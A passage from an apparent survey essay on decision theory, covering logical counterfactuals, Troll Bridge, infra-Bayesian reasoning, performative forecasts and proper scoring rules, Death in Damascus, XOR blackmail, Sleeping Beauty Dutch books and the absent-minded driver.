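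The discussion also compared the problem to chess. Suppose sacrificing your queen would let you force checkmate in four moves. You might reason that only bad players sacrifice their queens and that they would bungle the next three moves, so you should keep yours. The essay's author conceded that this reasoning can be sensible if you already have evidence that you play badly after such moves. But it is circular if the move looks bad only because you expect to play badly after it, and you expect to play badly only because the move looks bad.

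One possible fix is to change how a logical inductor responds to proofs. In the standard version, traders who back a proven sentence are sure to profit, so the agent comes to believe it. If a modified version would disbelieve a proof that the bridge explodes, then the existence of such a proof no longer guarantees that crossing leads to an explosion. The Löb argument fails and the agent crosses. But this agent must be willing to doubt some valid proofs, and it needs a good rule for choosing which ones.

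### Evaluating a precommitted copy

When people consider an act, they usually imagine just doing it, without asking what it would reveal about their reasons. An agent can do something similar by making a copy of its program that returns a fixed answer in the present situation and otherwise works as before. It then asks how much utility the copy would get.

In the five-and-ten problem, the copy fixed on $5 gets $5 and the copy fixed on $10 gets $10. Löb's theorem causes no trouble, because what each copy takes doesn't depend on what can be proved. Copies also do better than exploration in the security guard case. The interviewer reads the code of the copy that steals, sees that it will steal, and doesn't hire it.

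Replacing the agent's program with a copy fixed on one act resembles CDT's intervention, since both set the act from outside. But if a predictor works by running the agent's program, the replacement also changes the prediction. In Newcomb's problem with such a predictor, a copy fixed on taking one box therefore gets the million.

The method fails when another player's action depends on how the agent reaches its choice. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The other player is a program that cooperates only if its cooperation makes its opponent cooperate. A copy of the agent that always cooperates would do so anyway, so the program defects and the copy gets 0. A copy that always defects gets 1. The agent therefore defects and gets 1, although an agent that responded to the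 program's cooperation could have got 2.

One could avoid this by assuming that other programs treat a fixed choice and a reasoned one alike, but the agent can't make them do so. The troll, for example, could decide that an extra line of code is a dumb reason to cross.

### The Nirvana trick

Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* lets the agent contradict the assumptions about its policy that are built into a world, but makes the contradiction harmless. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is roughly a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent values each policy by how well it does in the worst case the set allows.

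To describe a predictor, Diffractor and Vanessa include one environment for each policy it might forecast. If the agent acts against the forecast in an environment, it enters "Nirvana", where its reward is infinite. An environment with the wrong forecast is then never the worst case, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. Here is how this works in Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor.

| Forecast built into the environment | Agent takes one box | Agent takes both |
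|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | Nirvana |
| Both | Nirvana | $1,000 |
| Worst case | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The infra-Bayesian agent takes one box. An EDT agent that gives no credence to wrong forecasts does too, but it can't condition on taking one box if it is already certain that it will take both. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't need a credence in its own policy.

We can treat the five-and-ten problem the same way, with one environment that assumes the agent takes the $5 and another that assumes it takes the $10. In the worst case, taking the $5 is then worth 5 and taking the $10 is worth 10. A contradiction can only make an act look better here, whereas a spurious proof uses one to make the $10 look worthless. If the agent had ruled out every environment except the one that assumes it takes the $5, it would expect infinite reward from the $10 and take it, so the trick would work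 like the chicken rule.

The infinite reward makes the mathematics awkward and limits the trick to policies that don't randomise. An agent that tosses a coin to decide between taking one box and taking both has some chance of contradicting either forecast, so even its worst-case expected reward is infinite. Diffractor and Vanessa instead have the agent use a source of randomness in its environment, which also lets them model agents whose coin may be biased.

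They also describe a version in which Nirvana gives the maximum reward of 1 at every later step. This is more elegant but covers fewer problems. Suppose a forecast concerns a situation that arises one time in a thousand, and a wrong forecast lowers the agent's reward by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Acting against the forecast raises its reward by at most 0.001 on average, so the environment with the wrong forecast can still be the worst case. According to an update to the essay, the trick had seemed like a hack but now follows directly from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

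### Learning which program one is

Jessica Taylor describes two alternatives to imagining that a program returns something it doesn't. She considers a robot that reads its own source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A on the same observations and gets X again. To work out what would have happened had it taken action Y, the robot seems to need an impossible world where A returns Y on those observations. Taylor calls such a world a logical counterfactual.

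Counterfactual nonrealism denies that there is any fact about what would have happened. An agent can then compare only material conditionals, which become useless once it knows what it will do. This makes it hard to judge another agent's choice, because an onlooker who has already computed the choice has nothing to compare it with. The view also doesn't prevent spurious counterfactuals. An agent that becomes sure of its action too soon can still prove that every other action leads to disaster, so it probably needs the chicken rule or exploration, and Troll Bridge is a problem for both.

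Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code. On this view, a robot that took Y would have had a different program, B, and would have read "B" when it looked at its code. So when a robot learns which act it takes, it also learns something about which program it runs. Suppose a robot that has not yet read its code is 99% sure that it runs a program that takes the $5, and 1% sure that it runs one that takes the $10. If it conditions on "I take the $10", it becomes certain that it runs the second program, which gets $10. A proof that the first program takes the $5 doesn't change this, so Taylor thinks the chicken rule is unnecessary. A robot that has already read its code has to return to the credences it held before reading it, which is why Taylor links this view to updateless choice.

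Demski objected that a world in which the robot has a different program may differ from the real one in other ways, since something must have led programmers to write that program. Suppose the robot has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always given 10 while going right gives 5. To consider going right, it has to imagine a robot that goes right despite this experience, and such robots might mostly exist in strange worlds. If going right gives 100 in a tenth of those worlds and 5 in the rest, its average value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5. This is more than the 10 from going left, so the real robot goes right and gets 5.

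The robot might not learn from this mistake. Demski considered programs that usually go left but go right whenever they have gone right on less than a certain share of turns. If about a tenth of these programs are in very rewarding worlds, the robot may be tempted to copy one of them whenever it has gone left more than about 90% of the time. He admitted that this argument was loose.

Taylor replied that it is even stranger to imagine a program that maximises a certain utility function yet picks the worse option. If the robot goes right, the natural conclusion is that it maximises something else or isn't a maximiser at all. This describes well what an onlooker should infer. But Demski's objection is about whether the robot should care how well such agents do in their own worlds, and Taylor's reply doesn't give the robot a reason to care.

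The view also doesn't determine which other program the robot should imagine. The smallest change would be a program that matches the original except in the present situation. This rules out the strange worlds if the robot also holds the rest of the world fixed, but it amounts to evaluating a precommitted copy, and so has the same problem when someone penalises special cases in the code. Taylor accepts that the theory is unfinished and expects it to have a lot in common with EDT, since both treat an act as evidence about what sort of agent you are. Demski later found it more plausible than he had at first, but still expected it to fail on the repeated choice between left and right.

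## Claims that affect whether they come true

An agent that hears a forecast of its own behaviour may change what it does. Both the forecaster and anyone who wants to learn from the forecast then have to allow for the agent's reaction.

### Accurate forecasts as fixed points

Let f(p) be the probability that an agent will act after hearing a forecast that it will act with probability p. The forecast is accurate only if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

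Suppose an agent acts with probability f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p when a forecaster announces probability p. If the forecaster announces 50%, the agent acts with probability 55%. If the forecaster then announces 55% instead, the probability rises to 58.5%. Each further correction of this kind closes 30% of the remaining gap to 2/3, which is the only accurate forecast.

Suppose a contrary agent is certain to act if told that its probability of acting is below 50%, and certain not to act if told any other figure. No forecast it hears is accurate, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the agent works.

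Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that a fixed point always exists if f is continuous (has no sudden jumps). For a single yes-or-no act, f(p) can't be below p at p = 0 or above p at p = 1, so a continuous f must equal p somewhere from 0 to 1. The contrary agent has no fixed point because its f jumps at 50%. There is exactly one fixed point if changing the forecast always moves the probability by at most a fixed fraction, below 1, of the change. In the first example, that fraction is 0.7.

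Smoothing out the jump makes an accurate announcement possible, but a slightly different announcement can still be off by several percentage points. Suppose the contrary agent's probability of acting falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the announced figure rises from 49% to 51%. Then announcing 50% would be accurate, but announcing 50.1% would lower the probability to 45%.

A better solution is to announce a disposition claim, such as "You will act if you hear a figure below 50%, and not otherwise", which is true whichever figure the agent hears. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) develops this remedy. In its example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid cases is above 1/2, and there are many cases only if the government doesn't impose it. Any single probability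 the forecaster gives is wrong, but "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does.

This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the government's decision. If the forecast also frightened people into staying at home, its claim about what happens without distancing could become false. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if you know only the causal graph, an accurate conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition cuts every link between the forecast and the outcome.

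### When several forecasts would be accurate

Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if they expect others to, and the probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, but the 60% forecast is unstable. A newspaper that starts slightly above 60% and keeps correcting its forecast will move up towards 90%, and one that starts slightly below will move down towards 10%.

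A customer who reads "90%" and knows that the newspaper publishes only accurate forecasts should be 90% confident of a run. But a forecast of 10% for the same bank would also have been accurate, so the forecast is evidence that the bank has made bad loans only if the newspaper would have chosen a different figure for a sounder bank.

Before reading the newspaper, the customer needs credences about which figure it will print. If these are 3/4 for 10% and 1/4 for 90%, the customer's credence in a run should be 30%. That is reasonable as a private credence but would be wrong as a public forecast, because printing "30%" would make the probability of a run about 25%.

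In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post, a reader objected to calling every fixed point a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a forecast of sunrise is accurate without affecting the sun. The reply suggested reserving the term for cases with at least two possible fixed points.

People can also have self-confirming beliefs about themselves. *On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post, gives the example of someone whose belief in their own competence leads them to improve, and recommends choosing the most productive of such beliefs. This is good advice only if the productive belief is a fixed point. With f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p, someone who convinces themselves that they are certain to act will still fail to one time in ten. A commenter similarly objected that perfectly predicting your own weakness of will doesn't prevent it.

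### Why rewarding accuracy can go wrong

One might expect forecasters to find the fixed points if their pay depends on accuracy. A scoring rule pays a forecaster according to the forecast and what then happens. It is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the outcome gets the best expected score only by reporting their true credence. The Brier score, for example, penalises a forecast p by (p − 1)² if the event happens and by p² if it doesn't. If the event has probability q, the expected penalty is

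(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who can't affect q can reduce only the first. But if q = f(p), the forecaster can also reduce the second by making the event more predictable. The example below uses f(p) = 0.2 + 0.7p.

| Forecast | Actual probability | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected penalty |
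|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.0025 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The forecaster scores best by announcing 100%, although the agent will then act with probability 90%. Even announcing 0%, which is wrong by 20 percentage points, scores better than the accurate forecast. If the score is instead the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, which is also a strictly proper rule, the best announcement is about 96%, and the agent would then act with probability 87%.

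Oesterheld and colleagues call a forecast performatively optimal if it gets the best expected score after accounting for its own influence on the outcome. They prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, there is a function f whose only fixed point is that number, but for which another forecast scores better. They also show that, under fairly mild assumptions, if one draws a smooth f at random, there is zero probability that an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

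This happens because a small inaccuracy adds very little to the penalty. Raising the forecast in the table from 2/3 by one percentage point increases the part of the expected penalty due to inaccuracy by 0.000009, but reduces the part due to unpredictability by about 0.0024.

For yes-or-no events, a scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to accurate as one likes, given a limit on how steep f is. But the stakes under any such rule must vary enormously across the range of probabilities, so Oesterheld and colleagues consider it impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. When they simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes, using the Brier score, the average distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it produced was 0.1.

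One way to avoid the problem is to stop rewarding the forecaster for influencing the outcome. If it sets each forecast to match the probability that the previous one produced, its forecasts go 50%, 55%, 58.5% and so on, and approach the fixed point. In the bank example, the final forecast depends on the first one, and the forecaster gains nothing by steering towards the more predictable outcome.

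Boeken and colleagues instead estimate the unpredictability and subtract it from the score. With the Brier score and two similar agents that hear the same forecast and act independently, the corrected score is the product of the two errors. If the forecast is 100%, the product is 1 when neither agent acts and 0 otherwise, so the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If the forecast is 2/3, the expected penalty is zero. The method needs at least two observations under the same forecast, so it can't score a forecast of something that happens only once.

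When somebody uses conditional forecasts to choose between options, a forecaster can sometimes expect a better score by lying. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time, and a decision maker takes whichever has the better forecast. An honest forecaster expects a Brier penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who gives the better option only a 20% chance of success, but forecasts the worse one accurately, makes the decision maker take the worse one and expects a penalty of 0.19. The lie isn't penalised because only the forecast for the chosen option is scored.

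*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes paying each of two forecasters their own score minus the other's. Steering the decision maker towards a more predictable option then helps both equally, so neither gains. If both lie to do this, either can do better by telling the truth. If one does, and the decision maker goes by the more favourable of the two forecasts, the decision maker takes the better option and the honest forecaster outscores the liar by an average of 0.09. Hudson proves that the decision maker always chooses the best option in equilibrium, but assumes that the forecasters know the true probabilities.

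### Death in Damascus

An agent can be contrary without meaning to be. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced to decision theory in 1978, a traveller must go to either Damascus or Aleppo. Death will be waiting in one of the cities, which it chose weeks ago by predicting where the traveller would go. The prediction is almost certainly right.

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0. If the traveller starts out 60% confident that Death will be in Damascus, CDT assigns 4 to Damascus and 6 to Aleppo, so it recommends Aleppo. But as the traveller becomes more confident of going to Aleppo, they also become more confident that Death will be there. Once they are 80% confident of that, Aleppo is worth 2 and Damascus is worth 8, so CDT recommends turning back.

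A CDT agent in this position will go to Aleppo if it thinks its chance of going there is below 50%, and to Damascus if it thinks that chance is above 50%. It behaves like the contrary agent from the start of this section, except that it is indifferent at exactly 50%. EDT avoids this instability because it conditions on each act separately. If the prediction is perfect, EDT values each city at 0, however confident the traveller is about where they will go.

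Philosophers call an act ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as the alternatives once the agent is confident of doing it. Neither city is a ratifiable choice. If the traveller can choose by a random process that Death can't foresee, giving each city a 50% chance is ratifiable, because each city is then worth 5. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it is better according to CDT whatever the agent expects to do.

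There can also be several ratifiable acts. In an example of Fusco's, someone can stay in Hoboken or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected them to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to go. Someone who is 75% confident of staying values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. On Brian Skyrms's theory of deliberation, they raise their credence in whichever act looks better than average, recalculate, and repeat until nothing changes. They end up certain that they will stay, and collect $10. Someone who began more than 40% confident of going would have ended up going and collecting $15.

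Fusco thinks an agent may look further ahead than this. Going to Secaucus looks worse at first, but it will look better by the time the agent is on the bus, so the agent may choose it. Her version of CDT therefore permits either act, while EDT recommends Secaucus.

### Laws of nature as predictors

Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have used the laws of nature to raise a difficulty for CDT. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics in which an agent has great confidence. Let H be a description of the distant past which, if D is true, guarantees that the agent will now raise its hand. The agent faces two separate problems:

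1. It wins a prize for raising its hand if D is true, or for keeping it down if D is false.
2. It gets $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever it does, and an extra $1,000 for keeping its hand down.

Raising the hand seems right in the first problem, because D is probably true. The second is a Newcomb problem, so under CDT you should keep the hand down. Elga proved that no single set of credences can support both choices for every size of prize.

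Suppose D has probability 0.9 whichever act the agent considers. If the agent raises its hand, D can be true only if H is true, so H has probability at least 0.9. If it keeps its hand down, H can be true only if D is false, so H has probability at most 0.1. Raising the hand then looks like a way to get the million, so the agent should raise it in the second problem too.

Fusco replies that the agent needn't have the same credences in both problems by the time it acts, because the prizes affect what it expects to do, and this affects what it thinks the laws predict. For example, her New Jersey agent starts out 75% confident of staying in Hoboken, and in the problem above it stays. In a second problem it starts with the same credences, but a predictor has given it $20 if she expected it to stay, and it can collect another $5 by going to Secaucus. It becomes confident of going, and goes. If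 the agent faces Elga's two problems at once, Fusco adds the prizes together, and the result is a Newcomb problem only if the first prize is less than $1,000.

This is a good answer to the proof, but changing the credences doesn't seem to be enough to solve the first problem. Suppose the agent holds the past fixed, as CDT normally requires, and let h be its credence in H. Raising its hand wins only if D is true, which requires H, so it wins with probability at most h. Keeping its hand down wins whenever D is false, and H guarantees that D is false when the hand is down, so it wins with probability at least h. So keeping the hand down is at least as good whatever h is. To prefer raising it, the agent has to hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, and in the second problem that would favour raising the hand as well. Fusco says her theory needn't settle whether the past or the laws would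 have been different if the agent had acted otherwise, but the first problem seems to require an answer.

### What reward-trained learners settle on

Learning programs can face the same instability when others respond to how they usually behave. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. Careful driving may do better in a test that picks careful or aggressive driving at random each day. But once other drivers learn that these cars are always careful, they may cut in front more often.

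The paper studies value-based learners, which estimate each action's reward and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In its version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes one box gets a reward of 10, and one that always takes both gets 5. But the predictor responds to the agent's policy and can't foresee each act, so under any given policy, taking both boxes gives 5 more than taking one. A learner that tries both actions keeps finding that taking both gives more, so it shifts towards taking both and ends up with 5.

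Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, provided its estimates become accurate for every action. In practice, that accuracy requires the learner to keep exploring indefinitely. If it stops, it may settle on taking one box, because it no longer finds out what taking both would pay.

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change continuously with the policy, but the learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it rates highest, except when it occasionally explores, never does this, so it never settles. The paper also constructs a three-action problem in which learners move away from the only ratifiable policy whenever they get close to it, even if they choose more smoothly.

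When an agent plays a symmetric game against a copy of itself, its policy is ratifiable if and only if both copies playing that policy is a Nash equilibrium. These learners can therefore settle only on defection in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas copies of the embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues later described can cooperate.

### XOR blackmail

A sender can also make a claim true by choosing when to make it. A homeowner worries about termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage, and thinks there is a 1% chance of having them. A letter arrives from an honest and perfect predictor, asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has termites, or the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter. ("XOR" is the logician's name for "exactly one of these".)

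Suppose the homeowner starts out undecided about how they would respond, and thinks their response has nothing to do with termites.

| Termites? | Response to a letter | Credence at the start | Does the letter arrive? | Loss | Credence after the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Pay | 0.495 | Yes | $1,000 | 0.99 |
| No | Refuse | 0.495 | No | $0 | 0 |
| Yes | Pay | 0.005 | No | $1,000,000 | 0 |
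| Yes | Refuse | 0.005 | Yes | $1,000,000 | 0.01 |

Once the letter has arrived, an agent that conditions on paying is certain that there are no termites, so it expects to lose $1,000. If it conditions on refusing, it is certain that there are termites, so it expects to lose $1,000,000. An EDT agent therefore pays, while a CDT agent refuses because paying costs $1,000 and has no effect on whether there are termites.

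The results look different if we calculate average costs before the letter arrives. A homeowner whose policy is to pay has termites 1% of the time and gets the letter the other 99%, so the average cost is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990. A homeowner whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only if there are termites, and loses $10,000 on average. As in the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent's policy affects what it will see. But here the policy doesn't affect the chance of termites, which matters most to the agent and is 1% either way.

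A defender of EDT can reply that the homeowner already has the letter. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. The averages above include people who never got a letter, and the homeowner knows they aren't one of them. The same reasoning from results favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The defender can also agree that refusing is the better policy, since a homeowner following EDT would commit to refusing if they could do so before any letter arrived.

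The reply is consistent, and it is right that an onlooker who sees a homeowner refuse after getting the letter should conclude that the house has termites. But among homeowners who get the letter, those who pay do better only because the predictor writes to them when their houses are sound. Out of 100,000 homeowners who would pay and 100,000 who would refuse, about 1,000 in each group have termites, and those who would pay also hand over $99 million in total. An EDT agent that expects to pay if a letter comes would therefore pay up to $990 in advance to anyone who could stop the letter.

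## Updating without counting the same evidence twice

The homeowner who pays the blackmailer has a correct credence about the termites, but a policy of paying costs more than refusing. An agent with a correct credence can also go wrong by using the same evidence twice, first to form the credence and then to work out what its choice would achieve.

### The calculator bet

The researcher Paul Christiano illustrates this with a bet on a mathematical statement X, to which an agent gives a probability of 1/2. The agent types X into a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator shows "true". Someone then offers the agent a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. The agent is now 99% confident of X, so the bet's expected value is 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × $1,000 = −$9.01, and the agent should refuse.

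Suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator. The agent cares about the total money the copies make. It knows that every copy that sees "true" will choose as it does, so when it conditions on accepting the bet, it adds up the results for all of those copies.

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Share of copies that see "true" | 0.99 | 0.01 |
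| Total result if they all bet, divided by N | $0.99 | −$10 |
| Credence before using the calculator | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Credence after seeing "true" | 0.99 | 0.01 |

With the updated credences, the bet is worth 0.99 × $0.99 − 0.01 × $10 = $0.88 per copy, so an EDT agent accepts. With the original credences, it is worth 0.5 × $0.99 − 0.5 × $10, or about −$4.50, so the agent refuses. The agent that updates first would risk up to $9,801 to win $1, as if it were 99.99% sure of X.

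Seeing "true" is evidence for X because more copies see it when X is true. The agent uses this fact to raise its credence to 0.99, then uses it again when it counts many winning copies and few losing ones. Christiano thinks the first use is the mistake. An EDT agent that cares about all its copies has to add up their results, and the sum already gives more weight to the case where X is true. On his view, this weighting is the update, so the agent shouldn't also update before calculating.

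The agent counts the evidence twice only because the calculators fail separately. If a single fault affected all of them, every copy would see the same answer, and N copies would bet whether or not X was true. The agent could then update first and still correctly value the bet at −$9.01 per copy.

Some readers defended the second count, but it makes an agent lose money. One argued that the number of copies that bet along with the agent is a real effect of its decision, so EDT is right to include it even after updating. But if the copies face 1,000 such statements, half of them true, and bet whenever they see "true", each copy wins $495 on the true statements and loses $5,000 on the false ones.

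Another reader pointed out that the agent has ignored the copies that see "false". If they can bet against X on the same terms, and the agent expects them to choose as it does, then 99% of all copies win $1 and 1% lose $1,000 whether or not X is true. The bet is then worth −$9.01 per copy at any credence in X, so updating makes no difference. This is a good answer when every copy gets an offer, but the double count returns if only the copies that see "true" get one.

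Training a learning program could produce the same error. Suppose N copies learn from a reward equal to the total money they make, and on each round only the copies that saw a particular one of the two answers may bet. When that answer is right, 0.99N copies each receive a reward of 0.99N. When it is wrong, 0.01N copies each receive −10N. If the answer is right half the time, the rewards for betting add up to about 0.98N² and the penalties to 0.1N², so the program learns to make a losing bet.

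### A guaranteed loss

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) constructs one against agents that update and then follow EDT. It uses the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday, and if the coin landed tails, they wake her again on Tuesday with no memory of Monday. "Halfers" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew she would wake in either case. "Thirders" say 1/3, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads.

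Christopher Hitchcock devised a Dutch book against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on tails. Each time she wakes, she pays 10 for a ticket worth 20 on heads. On heads she loses 15 and gains 10, and on tails she gains 15 and loses 10 twice, so she always loses 5. A halfer who follows CDT thinks every ticket is fairly priced. A halfer who follows EDT assumes that she makes the same choice at every awakening, so she expects buying heads tickets to gain her 10 on heads and lose her 20 on tails, and she refuses them.

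Rachael Briggs proved that halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT are both safe from Dutch books when Beauty always has the same information on waking. Both give tails double weight because it has two awakenings. The EDT halfer does this when she adds up payoffs, and the CDT thirder does it when she forms her credence. Beauty bets badly if she doubles the weight at both steps or at neither. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers on similar grounds, arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem.

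In Conitzer's version, Beauty wakes on both days, again without remembering Monday on Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a ticket worth 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket worth 33 if the second coin lands "opposite".

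| Second coin | Sunday's ticket | Tickets in white and black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely sequences of rooms include a white one, and the second coin shows "opposite" in two of those three, so halfers and thirders agree on a probability of 2/3 for "opposite". A CDT agent values the ticket at 2/3 × 33 − 24 = −2 and refuses it. An EDT agent assumes she would also buy the ticket in a black room, so she values buying at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. On Sunday, she would have valued this policy at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3.

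Conitzer explains that she is judging the black-room tickets from a biased sample. Seeing a white room rules out "black, then grey", the only sequence in which a ticket bought in a black room loses. She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one, but he finds this unreasonable, because if Kim is kind to someone standing on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too.

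The bets work even if the seller knows nothing that Beauty doesn't. They don't depend on forgetting either, since they also work against two people who reason alike and share a bank account, if one wakes only in white rooms and the other only in black ones.

Conitzer considers this a serious problem for EDT. But an EDT agent who kept her Sunday credences would refuse the white-room ticket, so the mistake could equally be in the update, as some commenters on the calculator bet concluded.

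### The absent-minded driver

A single agent can misuse a correct credence even without a bookmaker. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a driver who must take the second motorway exit to get home, an outcome worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the two junctions apart or remember whether he has already passed one, so he can only choose a probability p of continuing at each junction. His average payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3.

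He sets off with this plan and comes to a junction. He always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he thinks the probability that he is at the first is 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. Continuing with probability p is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² if he is at the first junction, as before, and 4(1 − p) + p if he is at the second. With weights of 3/5 and 2/5, the best choice is p = 1/3, which he values at 1.8, compared with 1.6 for his original plan. He therefore wants to change his plan although he has learned nothing he didn't expect, and if he always continued with probability 1/3, he would average only 1.

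The driver's credence of 2/5 that he is at the second junction is correct if he continues two thirds of the time. If he continued one third of the time, he would get there half as often. So he is evaluating the new policy with the old policy's chance of reaching the second junction. He could correct his credence and recalculate, but if he keeps doing this he settles on p = 4/9, which is still too low.

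Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They argue that the driver controls only what he does at this junction and should treat his behaviour at the other as fixed. Suppose he would continue with probability 2/3 there. If he continues now, he gets 2 on average if this is the first junction (probability 3/5) and 1 if it is the second (probability 2/5), so continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Exiting is also worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan.

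| What the driver does at a junction | Chance of continuing | Average payoff for the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the plan | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Recalculates the whole policy once | 1/3 | 1.00 |
| Recalculates until the answer stops changing | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| Holds his behaviour at the other junction fixed | 2/3 | 1.33 |

*The Forgetful Passenger* repeats the conclusion that the best decision at the planning stage is also the best on the road. This result assumes that junctions fall into separate groups and that the driver can't tell apart junctions in the same group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case where the best plan no longer looks best on the road.

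Holding the driver's choice at the other junction fixed can also preserve a bad plan. In the discussion of *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Wei Dai changed the payoffs to 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for passing both. The driver should continue at both junctions. But if he expects always to exit, he is sure he is at the first junction. He also expects that if he continued, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1.

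Caspar Oesterheld showed in the same discussion how an EDT agent can avoid this. The agent gives each route the probability it has under policy p, then divides that probability equally among the junctions on the route, so a route with two junctions gets no extra weight. In the original problem, the value of p on the road is then 4p(1 − p) + p², the same as before the trip. The method works because both junctions look the same to the driver, which was not true of Beauty's white and black rooms.

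### Am I the prediction?

CDT can reach similar results if the agent has different beliefs about where it is. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might assign a probability of 1/2 to being a simulation that the predictor is running to make its forecast. CDT then values taking one box at 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both, because in the simulation the agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

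Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that if the predictor's behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's chance of choosing each act, the agent can have credences about where it is that make CDT permit the policy that would have been best in advance. In one example, a woman plays the prisoner's dilemma with a twin who wakes twice. Each time, the twin behaves roughly as if she had simulated the woman three times and followed the majority. The woman should then think there is a 1/7 chance that she is herself and not one of the six simulations.

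CDT may also permit worse policies. If the predictor's behaviour jumps at some point, then in some cases no reasonable credences of this kind make CDT permit the best policy. The approach is most convincing when the predictor actually runs a copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with any prediction that is sure to match its choice. But if the predictor only studied the agent's DNA, the agent seems to have little reason to think it might be inside the forecast, except that thinking so would lead to good decisions.

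### Paying for better news

David Lewis objected that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him but think Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, so they offer a better case. John's captors toss a coin and will torture him if it lands tails. Before then, they keep him in a cell for two rounds and erase his memory after each. In each round he sees a light, which is red with probability 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if heads, and is otherwise green. One light is bright and the other dim, in random order. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to guarantee that any later light is red too, and he knows that he always makes the same choice on seeing red.

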